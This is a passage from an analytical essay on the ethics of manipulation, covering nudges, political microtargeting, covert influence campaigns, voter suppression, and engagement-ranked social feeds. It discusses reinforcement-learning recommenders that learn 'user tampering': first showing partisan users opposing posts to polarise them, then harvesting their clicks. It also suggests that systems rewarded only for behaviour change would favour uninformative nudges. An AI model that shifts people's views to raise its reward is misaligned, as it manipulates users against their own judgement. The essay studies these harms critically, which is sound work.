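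Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, argues that as nudges become less effective, their benefits usually shrink faster than the moral objections to them weaken. Suppose a government's undisclosed nudge reaches a million people and changes the behaviour of 14,000. All million people can object that the government acted without transparency, however few of them changed their behaviour. The harm does shrink with the effect if the objection is instead that people ended up with choices that did not reflect their own desires, because that applies to at most 14,000 of them.

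Structural nudges, which tend to inform people least, had the largest average effect both before and after Maier and colleagues' correction. An AI system rewarded only for changing behaviour would probably learn to use them more than explanations.

### A right not to be manipulated

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues for recognising this moral right now but starting with a narrow legal right, because a broad ban would be vague and might cover too much. The law would first prohibit the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money or time. Sunstein considers some of these a form of theft.

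Automatic enrolment is also one of the best-known nudges, so the proposal has to distinguish good uses of it from bad ones. In The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), Sunstein suggests banning companies from billing people under terms they did not actively accept, unless those people would clearly have agreed if asked. This exception returns to the "as judged by themselves" standard, but the company would need good evidence of what its customers want.

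In *Manipulated as a Way of Life* (2015), the psychologist Eldar Shafir accepts that the law should regulate egregious cases of manipulation. But he argues that manipulation is unavoidable, and that well-meaning institutions should be more willing to use it for good because otherwise they leave people at the mercy of those with worse intentions. As in the subway example, though, the fact that others will manipulate people does not show that a particular institution may do so.

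Sunstein's proposed legal right against manipulation would at first do little about attitude objectives. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), he said the most dangerous manipulation in America is probably political information that obscures what the world is like. But he would start with cases where people lose money or time, and he urges lawmakers to be cautious about politics. A campaign might manipulate people into trusting a ministry without causing them to lose money or time.

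### When everyone sees a different nudge

A nudge such as the arrangement of a cafeteria shelf is the same for every customer. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that use large amounts of data to adapt continuously to each person. Such a system, for example a social-media feed, chooses what to show someone, observes the response and adjusts what it shows next, while also learning from other people's behavior.

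A personalised nudge can leave people better off, "as judged by themselves", than a uniform one. A pension provider could set one default for a 25-year-old and another for a 60-year-old, and both might prefer this to a shared default. Whether a personalised nudge is manipulative depends on whether the system looks for the option that suits each person or the presentation that each person is least able to resist.

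Suppose a company wants 1,000 people to accept an offer and can present it in two ways, A and B. Half the people are susceptible to A and half to B. People accept 30% of the time when they see the version they are susceptible to, and 6% of the time when they see the other.

| What people see | Number who accept |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees A | 150 + 30 = 180 |
| Everyone sees B | 30 + 150 = 180 |
| Each person sees the version they are susceptible to | 150 + 150 = 300 |

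The personalised system gets a 30% acceptance rate using presentations A and B. An auditor who tests each on a random sample would find a rate of 18% and might conclude that both are easy to resist. Every opt-out button could be equally large and easy to press. On Saghai's test, the auditor would have to check whether each person could easily resist the version they received.

Hypernudges are also harder for the public to scrutinise. Customers can complain together about a cafeteria shelf because they have all seen it, but users can't see what a hypernudge showed other people and may not know that other versions exist. The operator could announce that it "personalises the experience", but this would not meet Bovens's demand that people be able to spot each nudge.

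The operator could fix some of this by recording every version, letting outside auditors see who received which one and why, and giving users a standard version to switch to. It could also tell people why they are seeing a particular version. Most of the disclosure experiments tested ordinary defaults, so they are a poor guide to how people would react. A message such as "we chose this wording because you tend to give in late at night" might well put people off.

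## What may a political campaign do to voters' opinions?

A political campaign decides which way it wants to move opinion, then selects the facts that help. Brown would object if a health agency wrote a screening leaflet this way, but few people object when a party does it. The usual defence is that the party is openly partisan, its rivals can answer, and voters make the decision.

### The defence from open rivalry

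Brown objected to "sneaky" persuasion because readers expect balance from a source that looks neutral. They don't expect it from a leaflet with a party's logo on it, so if the leaflet mentions no drawbacks to a tax plan, they don't infer that there are none. The other party has every reason to point out the drawbacks, and voters can remove the winner at the next election.

There is some evidence that competition between campaigns protects voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports, in a review of earlier research, that the effect of framing an issue shrinks, and often disappears, once people have heard both sides.

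However, a rival can answer only if it knows about the message and has the time and money to respond. Rivals may also prefer to keep quiet about the same thing. If both main parties expect to raise taxes after the election, neither has much reason to mention it.

### Must campaigners believe what they say?

The political theorist Keith Dowding asks for more than open rivalry. As Noggle sets out the view, persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative if it meets these conditions:

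- The speaker offers the reasons that convinced the speaker.
- The speaker wants to find the truth or reach an agreement together with the audience, and is willing to change position.
- Whatever arouses an emotion in the audience also aroused it in the speaker.
- The speaker really feels the emotions expressed.

Noggle gives the example of a politician who makes voters afraid of immigrants by portraying them as potential criminals. The politician is afraid of immigrants too, but only because they might become citizens and vote for the other party. The appeal is manipulative because the politician does not share the reason for fear that it gives voters.

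Hardly any campaign meets the second condition, since canvassers don't visit voters hoping to have their own minds changed. But Dowding had democratic deliberation in mind, and the conditions are meant to guarantee that persuasion is innocent, so failing one of them does not prove that a campaign is manipulative.

Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose two weaker conditions in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, which they consider necessary and sufficient. *Suitable reasons* requires speakers to think that the reasons they give support the claim, even if something else convinced them. *Testimonial honesty* requires them to try to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide anything that bears on their intentions. A candidate who went into politics because of defence can therefore talk to parents about schools, as long as she thinks her schools policy is a reason to vote for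 her.

A one-sided advertisement may fall short of testimonial honesty, because voters would want to know what it leaves out. Dowding and Oprea treat manipulation as a matter of degree, so an ordinary campaign advertisement might count as mildly manipulative. Competition between campaigns makes this easier to accept, because an opponent can supply the missing facts about a tax plan. But an opponent usually can't reveal the speaker's hidden motive, so competition excuses omitted facts much better than concealed intentions.

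Being sincere also doesn't require being accurate, so a politician who is terrified by a false rumour can pass on both the rumour and the terror without breaking any of these conditions. It may also be unclear whose sincerity matters, since, as Noggle points out, dozens of people may work on one advertisement. American law partly answers this by requiring federal candidates to state in their television and radio advertisements that they approve the message. This makes sense if the candidate can check every advertisement. But if an AI system writes thousands of versions and keeps the ones that score best, the candidate has at most approved the procedure for producing them.

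### Campaigns already test their messages

Campaigns were already using experiments to optimise their messages before AI systems could write them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from the technology company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched either one of the campaign's video advertisements or an unrelated public-service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had access to every relevant experiment, so campaigns could not hide the failures.

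| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Typical variation between advertisements (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Advertisements were often 50% better or worse than average, but the researchers could not reliably predict which would do well. They coded 617 advertisements for features such as negative tone, emotional appeal, new facts and the type of messenger, and the features that predicted success in one election usually failed to do so in another. A campaign that wants the best advertisement therefore has to test several, and may never learn why one did better than the rest. On Klenk's indifference account, choosing an advertisement this way looks much like the hospital software's choice of "90% survival".

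These effects were measured in surveys, just after people watched a video. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that they shrink about a hundredfold when the advertisement runs in a real campaign. Even so, their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend about 10–13% of their media budgets on experiments to test advertisements, assuming that untested television advertising costs $200 per vote. With testing, well-funded campaigns would spend around $50 less per vote won than small ones. This slightly weakens the defence of campaign persuasion based on rivalry between campaigns, because the richer side can afford more and better advertising.

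### How many votes do campaigns change?

Kalla and Broockman analysed 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then added nine of their own, all on door-to-door canvassing. The experiments covered real campaigns in the United States.

| Type of election and timing | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
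| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

These averages come from the earlier experiments. The first row is about one voter in 800, and the new experiments close to a general election also averaged roughly zero. The campaign in the earlier example of a close race moved 0.55% of voters, which is at the top of the range.

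The two sides' efforts did not simply cancel out, because the experimenters chose at random which voters to contact and the opposing campaign did not know who they were. Kalla and Broockman instead think that by election day most voters have absorbed the arguments they care about and follow their party. Campaigns can change more minds in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Most of those contests were competitive, so having an opponent did not cancel out persuasion.

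Results for online advertising look similar. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. This may be partly because campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. On Facebook, 46% of the presidential advertisements that users saw asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Allcott and colleagues caution that advertising may matter more earlier in a campaign or in less polarised elections.

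### Does microtargeting change the picture?

Microtargeting means choosing different messages for different people based on data about them. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested it in 2022, in experiments described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first watched advertisements about a US immigration bill or a universal basic income, or saw only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on whom. Over 5,000 new participants then each saw either the advertisement the model chose for them, the single advertisement that worked best overall, a random one or none.

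Targeting by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding further characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no extra benefit. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, described the results as "clearly not mind control".

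Having AI write the messages has not clearly changed this. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes over its best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found that customised messages were no more persuasive than a single generic one. (Longer conversations between chatbots and voters raise separate questions.)

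*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* found an advantage for advertisements matched to personality. It estimates that a typical improvement in the match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But it counts people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which they could do without changing their vote.

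Cambridge Analytica, whose work in Trinidad and Tobago came up earlier, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, and promised campaigns messages tailored to voters' personalities. This misuse of people's data was a serious wrong whether or not it won any votes. But if, as the evidence above suggests, tailoring messages to several characteristics persuades no better than tailoring them to one, the firm's detailed psychological profiles probably helped its clients much less than it advertised. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the firm and concluded in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard.

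### Contradictory promises

Ordinary tailoring of campaign messages is easy to defend. A party may, for example, tell families about family aid and students about student benefits (*Online Political Microtargeting*, 2025). Each group hears about the part of the programme that concerns it, and the party could send both messages to everyone.

Now suppose the party has £1 billion to spend and promises all of it to families in one advertisement and all of it to students in another. Each promise is credible only to people who haven't seen the other. The party could not send both advertisements to everyone and still be believed, so it fails the publicity condition.

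Davis describes a worse, real case in *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting*. A group called the Future Coalition PAC, which opposed Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, ran one advertisement presenting her as pro-Israel and another presenting her as pro-Palestine. It aimed each one at voters who were likely to dislike the position it attributed to her. A sincere opponent might object to either position, but it is hard to see how the same group could consider both good reasons to reject her.

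Rivals and journalists can expose this only if they can see both messages. Davis points readers to Meta's public ad library, where both appeared. A private conversation with an AI system leaves no public record unless the operator creates one.

### Hidden sponsors

A campaign that hides who is behind it cannot use the first part of the defence, that its partisanship is open. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian influence campaign. The operators disguised their Russian origins and ran a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. They also promoted an Israel-based think tank under the names of real researchers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The audience was apparently small.

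OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that campaigned against American data centres while hiding who was behind it. Many Americans oppose data centres for reasons of their own, so a defender of the campaign could say that coming from China doesn't make an argument against them any worse.

Anonymous political writing also has a respectable history. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius".

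But readers of "Publius" could see that the writer was using a pen name, and they could judge the essays' arguments for themselves. Operators who put researchers' names on work those researchers did not write are relying on trust they have not earned. Most people can't check claims about foreign affairs, so they have to consider who is making them. Hiding a government's involvement takes away information they would use, so it breaks Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition even when the individual claims are true.

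### Messages that keep people from voting

Campaigns that try to keep their opponents' supporters from voting can't defend themselves by saying that voters decide. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 13,500 American adults who used a tool that recorded the Facebook advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers counted 59,771 showings of advertisements they classed as voter suppression, all from sponsors who had not reported their activities to the authorities. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of closely contested states saw a disproportionate number of these advertisements.

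The researchers then matched participants to official voting records. After weighting the groups to be alike on 35 characteristics, they found that turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen such an advertisement and 67.75% among those who had not. The estimated difference was much larger, about 17 percentage points, among the most heavily targeted voters, but that estimate is imprecise.

This was not a randomised experiment, and the result depends on the comparison group. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in turnout between people who saw suppression advertisements and people who saw no political advertisements. Their figure of 4.7 million lost votes nationally also looks too high, because it is 1.86% of about 250 million adults and would be right only if every adult in the country had seen one of the advertisements.

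Their definition is also broad enough to include promoting a third-party candidate and attacking a candidate from the voter's own side, both of which can give people a real reason to change their vote or stay at home. An open call for a boycott can also be sincere. The clear abuses are lies about how to vote and boycott calls from people who pretend to belong to the group they want to keep from voting. For example, Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as an African American group and posted an advertisement that told readers "Don't go to vote."

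The law does not always cover such cases. A man who helped spread fake Clinton advertisements with the slogan "Avoid the line. Vote from home" was convicted in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

### When the government promotes itself

A governing party may campaign for re-election with its own money. If a ministry spends public money on the same aim, competition between parties mostly fails to justify it. Taxpayers who oppose the government have to pay for the message, the opposition has no equivalent budget, and readers may mistake a ministry's advertisement for neutral information.

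In the United States, Congress's annual spending laws have long banned unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets the ban as covering material that inflates the importance of an agency or its officials, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda, which conceals the agency's role. The Hatch Act of 1939 bars most federal employees from using their official position to influence an election.

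In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda. The agency had written a message in favour of clean water and asked supporters to let an online service post it from their own accounts at the same time. The message reached an estimated 1.8 million people, who had no way to tell that the agency had written it. The GAO can publish such findings but has no power to impose penalties.

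In Britain, official guidance requires government communications to be objective and explanatory, and prohibits using public money for party-political ends. Ministers may still explain and defend their policies. Stricter rules apply before elections, and the law bars the government from publishing material about a referendum question in the last 28 days before the vote.

In April 2016, well before the 28-day period began, the British government started sending households a leaflet that recommended staying in the European Union. The leaflet and its online promotion cost £9.3 million, while the official campaign on each side could spend at most £7 million. Sending it then was legal, but the campaign to leave had no comparable way to answer.

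Both countries' rules leave some cases unclear, because an advertisement about a popular tax cut also makes the government more popular. Investigators usually have to infer the purpose from the wording and timing. An attitude objective would make this easier, since it states the purpose. A ministry that tells an AI system to raise the share of people who know about a tax credit is informing them, but one that tells it to raise the minister's approval rating can hardly claim that the popularity was a side effect.

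### The European Union's rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers advertising by or for political actors, as well as other advertising designed to influence a vote or a law. It addresses several of the problems above:

- **Labels.** Each advertisement must state that it is political, who paid for it and which election, referendum or law it concerns. It must also disclose any targeting and link to a notice with further details, including the amount spent.
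- **Targeting.** Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if they collected it from those people, who must have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, is banned.
- **Foreign sponsors.** In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising about it.

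Labels may not make targeted messages less persuasive. In three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings about advertisements tailored to their personalities, but the advertisements kept their persuasive advantage. Disclosure does not seem to weaken nudges either. A label is still useful if rivals and journalists can learn from it whom to question. Labels do little about operators who hide behind a website of copied research, because these operators don't need to buy advertisements and would not label them honestly if they did.

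Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU before the rules took full effect. Google cited legal uncertainty and practical difficulties, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal removed most paid microtargeting from two of the largest advertising platforms, but it also took away a fairly cheap way for new parties to reach people who had never heard of them. Parties can still post on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for free, but the platforms' ranking systems largely determine who sees the posts.

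## What does optimising for engagement do to people's views?

The ranking systems that determine who sees a party's posts mostly optimise for engagement, such as clicks and replies. Nobody programs them to promote particular opinions, but they may still change opinions, because what people think depends partly on what they read.

### The ranking loop

When a user opens the app, the system goes through roughly these steps:

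1. Predict how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or keep watching each available post.
2. Combine the predictions into one score per post.
3. Show the posts with the highest scores first.
4. Record what the user does, and retrain the prediction model on it.

In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple version of the score is a weighted sum:

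$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{k} w_k \, p_k(i)$$

Here *pₖ(i)* is the predicted probability that the user responds to post *i* with behaviour *k*, and *wₖ* is the value the company puts on that behaviour.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A calm post that would get likes from 10% of users and replies from 1% scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A provocative post that would get likes from 4% and replies from 4% scores 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44. The provocative post ranks higher, although fewer people like it and many of the replies may be furious.

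### Why a system might change its users

A system that only predicts the next click treats the user as fixed, but one that plans over many sessions can also increase engagement by changing the user, in particular by making them more predictable.

Suppose a user wants cooking videos on half of all days and politics on the other half, and clicks only on what suits that day's mood. The system can't observe the mood, so either recommendation has a 50% chance of a click. It could also show an alarming political post, which has only a 40% chance of a click but leaves the user so preoccupied with politics that they will want it on 80% of days.

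| First session | Second session | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking or ordinary politics: 0.5 | Cooking or ordinary politics: 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Alarming post: 0.4 | Ordinary politics: 0.8 | 1.2 |

A ranking system that counts only the first click would not choose the alarming post, but one that counts clicks over two sessions would, even if it gave the second click only half the weight of the first. The user's new interest makes them easier to predict, but not necessarily happier. A company can also reintroduce this long-term incentive without building a system that plans, by testing several ranking algorithms and keeping the one whose users return most often.

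Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call the general problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering when, in some situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

They tested the idea on five simulated users. Each user received 30 recommendations, and each recommendation came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender was rewarded for clicks and used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each choice.

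With left-wing users, the recommender spent about the first quarter of the session working out their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users had become more partisan, and it collected their clicks on left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

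This is early theory, and the result depends on a rule that the researchers built in. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites field experiments in which exposure to the other side increased polarisation and others in which it reduced it. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find and use a way to change people if one exists and increases its reward, but not that any real platform's algorithm has found one. In the simulation, a crude strategy of recommending at random for ten posts and then sticking with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards to tampering, yet training repeatedly led to tampering.

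### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012 Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' feeds for a week to see whether their friends' moods were contagious. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. Each post containing a positive word (for some users) or a negative word (for others) had a 10–90% chance of being hidden when the user loaded the feed. Control groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random.

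People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny, and a count of emotional words is a rough measure of how people feel.

The reaction was much larger than the effect. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* traces the outrage to complaints that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules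 on research with human subjects. But Verma was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

### What happened when researchers switched feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one for about three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related studies of posts from like-minded sources and of reshared posts on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

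Milli and colleagues looked at immediate reactions instead. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts chosen by the ranking algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological posts in standard deviations.

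| What users rated | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt at political posts | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political choices. This counts against the claim that ranking only gives people what they want. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so the posts that kept them there were not always the ones they said they valued.

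Asking users what they want is not a complete remedy, though. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less hostile. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. (The pool contained only about twenty posts per person, and a platform with millions to choose from might do better.)

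Gauthier and colleagues then tested whether X's feed changes opinions over a longer period. In the summer of 2023 they paid US users to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

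| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities in common with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved all three outcomes about five to seven points in a conservative direction, and each change was statistically significant. Switching it off did not significantly change any of them. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

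The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists, and far fewer from news organisations. People who had switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to.

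There are reasons for caution. Only about 1,200 of the participants started on the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it themselves, they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

### Why the results differ

The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, and on X that had no detectable effect on political attitudes either. If early exposure has lasting effects, we can infer little about the algorithm's original effect from a null result when it is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues also cite evidence consistent with lasting effects. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook altogether, which also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, reduced polarisation.

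The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other party right after reading a post, a feeling that may fade within the hour. The Meta researchers asked about general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side are fairly stable in adults, but many people had probably not yet made up their minds about a new criminal investigation.

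A ranking algorithm's political effect depends on what people post, what they react to and what the company changes. Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so its ranked feed may have been unusually mild at the time. X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking affects which posts get written. If hostile posts get more attention, politicians and publishers have a reason to write more of them. Everyone, including the control group, then sees more hostility, so comparing the groups can't detect the increase. The effect of engagement ranking could therefore be larger than any of these experiments suggests, though no one has shown that it is.

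### Turning down the hostility on purpose

Piccardi and colleagues tested whether a feed could make people less hostile. In the summer of 2024, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for political violence, dislike of the other party's supporters and opposition to cooperating with them. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

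The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people finished it. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added extra ones for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare the first change to about three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison overstates the change, because the estimate's range of uncertainty ran from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the day after the experiment. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no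 detectable difference in the effect between the parties.

This is consistent with the null results from switching whole feeds. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they expected to matter and cut exposure to them by 91%. They found no significant loss of engagement, so a platform might be able to do the same without losing much engagement.

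### Is a deliberate target worse than an accident?

Most people would probably choose a feed that makes them a little less hostile over one that makes them angrier. But the kinder feed is arguably more manipulative, because somebody has decided how millions of people should feel about their political opponents, whereas a feed may make people angrier without anyone intending it.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. An effect stops being an accident once the operator knows about it and carries on. Outsiders often can't tell the difference in any case. X's algorithm might favour conservative posts because they get more reactions, or because someone at the company wanted it to. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study had found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, under different owners, which is some evidence for the first explanation. The effect on users'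 opinions is the same either way. (Whether influence without intent can count as manipulation is a separate dispute.)

A deliberate policy also has an advantage over a side effect, because somebody can state it for critics to challenge. "We show you fewer posts that support political violence" is easy to defend in public. An unintended shift never has to meet the publicity condition, since nobody proposed it. Jongepier and Klenk observe that people manipulated online often don't know whom to hold responsible.

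The stronger objection is about who decides which way people's feelings should move. There is no correct level of warmth towards the other party, and sometimes people ought to feel less warmly towards it. If a party's leaders tried to overturn an election, a system rewarded for increasing warmth would get more reward by hiding accurate reports of the attempt. The extension did not have this incentive, because it judged posts by their content and was not rewarded for readers' answers. This difference is a good reason to prefer rules about content to targets for feelings.

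Rules about content still involve political judgement. One of the listed features was opposition to compromise with the other party, which can be a reasonable position, although the extension moved a post only if it also had at least three of the other features. Before the intervention, the model classified 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. This may reflect a real difference in what the two groups were seeing, but a party that lost more of its reach would want proof of that.

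Unlike the people in Facebook's experiment, these participants had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, yet 74% reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. But people who rarely scroll to the bottom of their feed are unlikely to see a post moved there. A platform that did this to everyone without telling them would be making the same mistake as Facebook, although its motive would be better.

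The most defensible way to make users calmer through their feeds is a setting they turn on themselves. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents the tool partly as a way to give people control over their own feeds, and the team has released its code. Someone who wants to be less angry at their neighbours and chooses a feed that helps is pursuing their own goal. But the angriest users may be the least likely to choose it. A platform could reach them by making the calmer feed the default, as long as it announced the change, published the rule and kept the off switch easy to find. Under those conditions, deliberately trying to calm users seems more legitimate than changing their attitudes as an unexamined side effect. Without those conditions, a company's good intentions do little to justify managing its users' feelings.

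### What the law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what their systems recommend. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. These larger platforms must assess the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and mental health, and reduce those risks, if necessary by changing their algorithms. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

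The right to a feed without profiling offers limited protection, because a feed that shows everyone the most popular posts would qualify and could still reward provocation. The X experiment also suggests that switching comes too late for many people, since they keep following the same accounts. Three-quarters of its participants started on the ranked feed, which was the default.

The Act also prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, though it is less clear how far this applies to the order of posts. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act because it was addictive. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

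In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so people who sue over addictive design challenge the product rather than the posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. Such cases are about compulsive use and its effects on young people's health, so they would not cover a feed that changed adults' politics without taking up much of their time.

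The US Constitution may give more protection to a feed designed to influence attitudes than to one that influences them as a side effect of maximising engagement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as a form of speech, but left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that chose to rank hostile posts lower would have a stronger free-speech defence than one that only maximised clicks. A law that forced every platform to rank those posts lower could be challenged on the same ground.

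## How far can AI systems shift attitudes, and does accuracy suffer?

Unlike a ranking system, which can only choose among posts that people have already written, a chatbot writes its own messages and can answer objections for as long as someone keeps typing. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. By June there was evidence that it could be more persuasive.

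### Chatbots against champion debaters

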